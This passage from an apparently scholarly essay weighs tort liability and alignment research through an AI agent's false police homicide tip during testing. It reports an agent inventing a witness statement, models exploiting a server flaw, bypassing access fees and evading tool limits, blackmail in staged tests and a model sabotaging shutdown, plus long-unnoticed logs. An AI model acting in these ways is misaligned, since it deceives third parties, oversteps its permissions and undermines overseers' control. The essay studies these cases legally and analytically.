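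Holding the chatbot itself responsible might suit such answers better, if the responsibility is modest. A chatbot can withdraw a false statement and give the correct one when a user objects. Liang's app at first stood by its false statement, which most people would call a failure in the conversation itself. But even if Löhr is right that people should hold chatbots to some of the rules of conversation, the app owned nothing and could not have paid Liang 100,000 yuan, so a debt like that would have to fall on someone with money.

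The court could reject Liang's claim without settling any of this. A civil judge has to decide whether the defendant legally owes the claimant something. The claim fails if the company made no declaration of intent and no carelessness of its own caused a loss. The judge does not have to determine who, if anyone, promised the money. The court's view of when it is reasonable to rely on a chatbot also depends on current expectations, so the same chatbot statement could lead to a different result in ten years.

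The law can also impose a duty where philosophers find no promise. A statute could require every business to honour what its chatbot offers customers, and the customer would be paid even if philosophers still disagreed about whether the machine had made a promise. Löhr would say that such a law had bridged the gap, which implies that the gap existed before.

Liang's case is easy because he had little reason to believe the offer and lost nothing by it. Suppose instead that a user asks a chatbot for a reminder the day before a refund deadline, and it replies that it will send one, although the app cannot send reminders. The user reasonably relies on the reply, waits for the message, misses the deadline and loses the money. Löhr can fairly say that nobody made the promise, since the company knew nothing of the conversation and the chatbot cannot be bound. But the company is still responsible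 for the lost refund, because it released a chatbot that offers a service the app does not have, and an ordinary test would have revealed this.

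## An AI agent's false police tip, judged by liability law and by alignment research

A chatbot's false promise is only text, but an AI agent can carry out a task in several steps on its own, for example by using a web browser. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police.

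The model filled in and submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

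Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of behaviour and three others. In those three, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

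### A claim under the Chinese fault rule

Suppose a Chinese company had run the same test and its agent had sent the tip to a Chinese police site. Nobody asked for a false tip, so there would be no malicious user to sue. One company developed, ran and used the model, so the blame could not be divided among several companies.

The wrongful act would have to be the company's, since the AI cannot be a defendant. The company sent an agent to live websites, left it free to submit forms, and did not notice the false tip for 72 days.

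On the real facts, the claim fails for lack of damage. The police spent some time searching their records, but no detective followed the lead. The murder victim's family might be upset that a machine had invented a witness. But Article 1183 of the Civil Code allows damages for emotional harm only when an infringement of personal rights causes serious distress, and the tip contained nothing about the family.

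Now suppose that the page had described a suspect, the description fitted a local man called Gao, and the tip had reached a detective. The police question Gao for a day. He loses wages, and his neighbours begin to avoid him. Gao has suffered damage, but he must also prove that the police would not have questioned him anyway, which is difficult if they already suspected him. The detective's decision to act on the tip probably would not break the legal link between the tip and the damage, because a police form exists to give detectives leads to follow.

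The table applies the fault factors in the 2026 Opinions to Gao's case.

| Factor | Facts | Effect on the company's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An internal test, but on a live police form about a murder | Increases it |
| Autonomy | The agent chose the task, wrote the tip and sent it without approval | Increases it, because the company removed the human check |
| Transparency | The company kept logs, but the police did not know an AI had written the tip | Mixed |
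| Potential risk | A false lead can waste police time or implicate an innocent person | Increases it |
| Scope of impact | One tip, but a test on randomly selected sites | Mixed |
| Preventive measures | Bans on logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not on forms | Reduces it slightly |
| Technical possibilities | The company could have blocked submissions or used saved copies of pages | Increases it |
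| User's foresight and control | The company was itself the user | Increases it |

The company's list of bans shows that it knew an agent might do harm on live websites. Fault requires only foresight of that general kind of harm, so it would not help the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a false murder tip. The company could also argue that its ban on destructive submissions covered false tips. That would help if a person had been following the instructions, but a careful tester should not rely on the model under test to decide what counts as destructive.

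The Fudan report on superintelligence observes that when a system can divide up a task and choose its own methods, a single instruction no longer fully determines its behaviour. This makes the exact result harder to predict, but it is also a reason to use technical limits as well as instructions. For example, test software can block POST requests, the type browsers use to send most forms. This would also stop some harmless searches, but that matters little in a test.

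The 72-day delay did not cause Gao's loss if the police questioned him on the third day and good monitoring would have found the tip within a week. The delay would matter if he remained a suspect for two months. The notice rule in the 2026 Opinions would not help Gao, because he cannot notify an AI company until he learns that an AI wrote the tip.

Gao would therefore have a good case on fault, but the real police department would have no claim for damages, even though the company was equally careless in both cases.

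### Why the model did it, and whether it would do it again

Alignment researchers would treat the two cases alike, because the model did the same thing whether the tip went to a spam folder or reached a detective. They would first ask why the model sent the tip.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This explanation fits the cases about fees and tokens better than the police tip, since nothing had prevented the model from using the form. The tip also does not look like agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The known facts give no sign that Haiku had its own aim concerning the murder.

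Several other explanations are possible. The model had to invent example tasks, and sending a tip is the obvious example for a page with a tip form. It may have treated the page as an exercise in which an invented witness would do no harm. It may have written as an imaginary member of the public, without distinguishing between writing fiction and sending it to someone. Or it may have identified the form as real and still put finishing the task ahead of telling the truth.

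These explanations suggest different remedies. If the model mistook its surroundings, clearer information about them might be enough. If it valued finishing over honesty, developers would need to reward it in training for leaving a form unsent.

Researchers can test the explanations by replaying the episode with changes. Anthropic did this after more serious incidents, in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It added stronger signs that the setting was real to the record of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

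The same method would work for the tip. Suppose researchers show Haiku a saved copy of the page 1,000 times, and in half of the runs tell it that detectives read every submission. If it sends a false tip in 300 of the 500 runs without the notice and only 10 of the 500 with it, a mistake about its surroundings is a good explanation. If the two numbers are similar, that explanation is probably wrong. One weakness is that the model might recognise the saved copy as a test and behave better than it would on the live site.

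Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safety when working autonomously, its broader alignment and its tendency to find shortcuts in tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had perfect scores on tests for agentic misalignment, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had attempted blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in one set of evaluations.

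Those tests threatened a model, for example with replacement, or gave it conflicting goals. The July task did neither. A judge could treat the perfect score as evidence that the company had taken care to prevent blackmail, but it is very weak evidence that the company had taken care over how the model used forms on strangers' websites.

Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely. The model might learn only to avoid police forms, so to find out whether the change works, Anthropic would have to test the model on forms that were not in its training, such as a hospital's complaints form or a tax office's fraud report.

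### Misconduct without damage, and evidence without compensation

The incident suggests that liability law offers little guidance on misconduct that causes no damage, and that alignment research offers little on who should compensate a victim, and both claims are partly right.

Chinese tort law allows some claims before any damage occurs. Under Article 1167 of the Civil Code, a person can ask a court to stop a wrongful act that endangers their safety or property, and to remove the danger. If Gao learned that an agent was still sending tips that fit him to the police, he might use this article before anyone questioned him. But the article requires an identifiable person who is in danger and knows about it, and in July 2026 there was no such person.

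Public law can also apply without damage, but it fits this incident poorly. China punishes people who deliberately disturb public order with false reports to the police, and nobody at the company intended to make one. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem by means such as further training, which makes an alignment technique part of a legal duty. However, Article 2 excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an internal test would probably fall outside the Measures.

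Alignment research cannot settle who should bear Gao's loss. Even if researchers proved that the model had mistaken the page for an exercise, a court would still have to decide whether that mistake was the company's responsibility. But their results could help Gao win. If adding one sentence reduced false tips from 60% to 2%, he could argue that leaving it out was careless and that the omission probably caused this tip.

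After Anthropic's report, a company whose agent sends the police a false tip in 2027 can hardly claim that nobody could have expected it. Companies therefore have a reason not to publish their failures, since people who later sue them could use the reports as evidence. A legislature could weaken that incentive by making such reports compulsory.

### Chinese writing on value alignment

Chinese authors often ask whose values a model should follow. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a Fudan report on global AI governance, Yao Xu and colleagues argue that the way developers train models makes worldwide alignment hard. Only about 1,500 of some 7,000 languages have enough digital material for large-scale training, and the leading models rely mainly on English and a few other Western languages. When hospitals or courts elsewhere use such a model, its output may be wrong about local life.

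The superintelligence report proposes an "ethicist AI" that would study the shape of moral disagreement by mapping how people from different cultures judge an action. The report predicts that judgements about theft will form one connected cluster and judgements about abortion will form two separate ones. The system should then leave room for both views on abortion.

The police tip is an easy case by that test. Few moral traditions approve of inventing a witness to a murder, and Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Disagreement about values would matter more if an agent had to decide whether to report its user's father for theft. Confucius thought a son should conceal his father's theft, but many police officers would disagree.

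Some philosophers want to replace the idea of alignment. Sun Kaiqi proposes a balance between human and AI subjects, and Yang, Chen and colleagues propose moving from one-way alignment to a two-way contract (共契) between people and machines. Under their contract, a system that could not resolve a moral conflict would stop and refer it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. They also cite an article by Chen Ximeng and colleagues, in the first 2026 issue of 自然辩证法研究, on whether human-in-the-loop alignment is feasible and reasonable.

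Their proposal includes a formula for deciding when to stop. For each piece of incoming text, the system calculates how badly it predicted that piece and subtracts the error of an idealised reference model:

friction = sum of (the system's prediction loss − the reference model's prediction loss)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that appeared. When the total exceeds a threshold, the system stops and a second program examines the conflict.

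This would probably not have stopped the false tip. A web page about a murder and a form asking for information are ordinary text, which both models would predict well, so the total would stay low. The formula measures how surprising a situation is, and a wrong action can be unsurprising. The threshold is also hard to set. The report's sample code uses 0.5, but with natural logarithms, a single word would add about 0.69 if the system gave it half the probability that the reference model did. An agent with that threshold might stop all the time.

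A contract between people and AI also does little for third parties. The Philadelphia police had no agreement with Anthropic or its model, and Gao would not have had one either. Tort law exists largely for people harmed by someone they have no contract with.

The report is more conventional on responsibility. It borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea of blameworthiness to justify condemning a harmful system together with its investors, developers and deployers. It says that AI is not a legal or ethical subject, though a later chapter gives a superintelligence a vote equal to a person's on changes to the contract. Zhang Ping of Peking University, an adviser to the report, raises the more practical problem of how to divide liability when several actors together cause harm. If a shopping agent gave false information to a bank's agent, which then froze a customer's account, perhaps neither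 company would have foreseen the combination.

### Whether alignment is a legal duty, and failure a fault

Chinese rules already impose some duties that resemble alignment. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to take steps against discrimination when choosing training data and designing and improving models. In 2026 ten government departments issued trial measures on AI ethics reviews, whose principles include keeping systems controllable and trustworthy. These duties are administrative and give a person like Gao no separate right to compensation.

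The superintelligence report warns that rigid duties could suppress innovation. It draws on Zhang Ping's support for flexible legislation, including declaratory clauses that set a direction and build consensus. A clause stating that AI should respect human values might influence what a judge considers careful conduct, but it would rarely decide a case by itself because it would not specify which test or safeguard the company should have used.

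An alignment failure is not automatically fault under Article 1165, since even a careful company may produce a model that misbehaves. It becomes evidence of fault when the company skipped a suitable test, ignored earlier incidents or gave the model powers the task did not require. Those unneeded powers are the best argument against the company in Gao's case.

Such judgements are harder if, as Yao and colleagues argue, training a model on people's ratings secures only outward compliance, and nobody can tell from its behaviour whether its reasoning follows the rules. Good test scores would then be a weaker defence than they look. But a company could reply that no developer yet knows how to guarantee more than outward compliance. It is therefore easier to fault a company for how it deployed a model than for failing to align it perfectly.

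The two Fudan reports disagree about how serious the alignment problem is. The one on superintelligence lists value alignment beside privacy among the problems that engineers can largely solve without a social crisis. Yao and colleagues treat hidden disobedience as a possible source of disaster. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of scenarios and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. The tests were staged to reveal bad behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, but they do show that engineers had not yet solved alignment.

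### Loss of control

Official Chinese warnings about AI have also become stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

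The police tip is not an example of losing control in this sense, because Anthropic could stop the agent at any time and later disconnected its evaluations from the live internet. But it could not stop an action it had not noticed. Yao and colleagues write that the human role in military AI often shrinks to formal approval or symbolic supervision, and they argue that human control must be credible and effective, not merely claimed. Anthropic's oversight did not meet that standard, because nobody read the agent's logs for ten weeks.

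If humans truly lost control of an AI system, compensation would come too late, because the company might be bankrupt and the victims dead. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend international red lines, a guaranteed human power to intervene, and ways to trace failures and assign responsibility.

### Western attempts to connect the two

Recent legal work on AI agents often begins with the law on people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and sanctions, may work poorly for AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. The ten weeks of undetected misconduct support Kolt's doubts about monitoring.

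Under Chinese law, a company could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Article 1191 of the Civil Code makes an employer liable for harm its staff cause while doing their work. If an intern had invented the tip, Gao could sue the company without proving that its managers were careless. Because an AI agent is not an employee, he must prove the company's own fault. This difference is hard to justify when the company chose the software and profits from it.

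*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, treats obeying the law as part of alignment. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings should be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the people they work for. A model trained this way might have recognised that a false witness statement was illegal. The approach also partly answers the question of whose values to use, since laws come from public institutions rather than a company. It is less helpful where the law is unclear or unjust, and an agent that believed it was in a simulation might still send the tip.

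Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI relies more on limits outside the model. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' summary, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly. Blocking form submissions during a test would be a technical control, and it would work whatever the model believed.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The police tip fits the phrase "unintended actions" well, and the draft would direct claims to the company best able to change the model's training.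 But if compensation still depended on a loss, the Philadelphia police would recover little or nothing. The evaluators might have done more good than liability by finding the gap in the instructions or reading the logs sooner.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses the problem that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Weil would make developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems. He would also have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure could have led to disaster, so that the company pays for that risk while it still can.

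Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that would cost 10 trillion dollars. The expected loss is 10 million dollars. If the same defect will probably produce ten smaller cases that reach court, each award should include about 1 million dollars for the risk of disaster, on top of the actual loss. A developer facing those awards would have a reason to spend up to 10 million dollars to remove the defect.

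The main objection is that courts have no reliable way to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were one in 100 million, the right addition would be 10,000 dollars per case instead of 1 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the actual loss will be constitutional. Weil can reply that ignoring the risk treats it as zero, which is certainly too low. That is a good reason to impose some cost on developers, but safety rules or compulsory insurance could do so without requiring a jury to estimate the probability.

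The police tip shows another limit of Weil's method. The method needs a smaller case with a victim who sues, but some of the incidents that give the most useful warnings injure nobody. A Chinese court also could not use the method without new legislation, because Article 179 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them.
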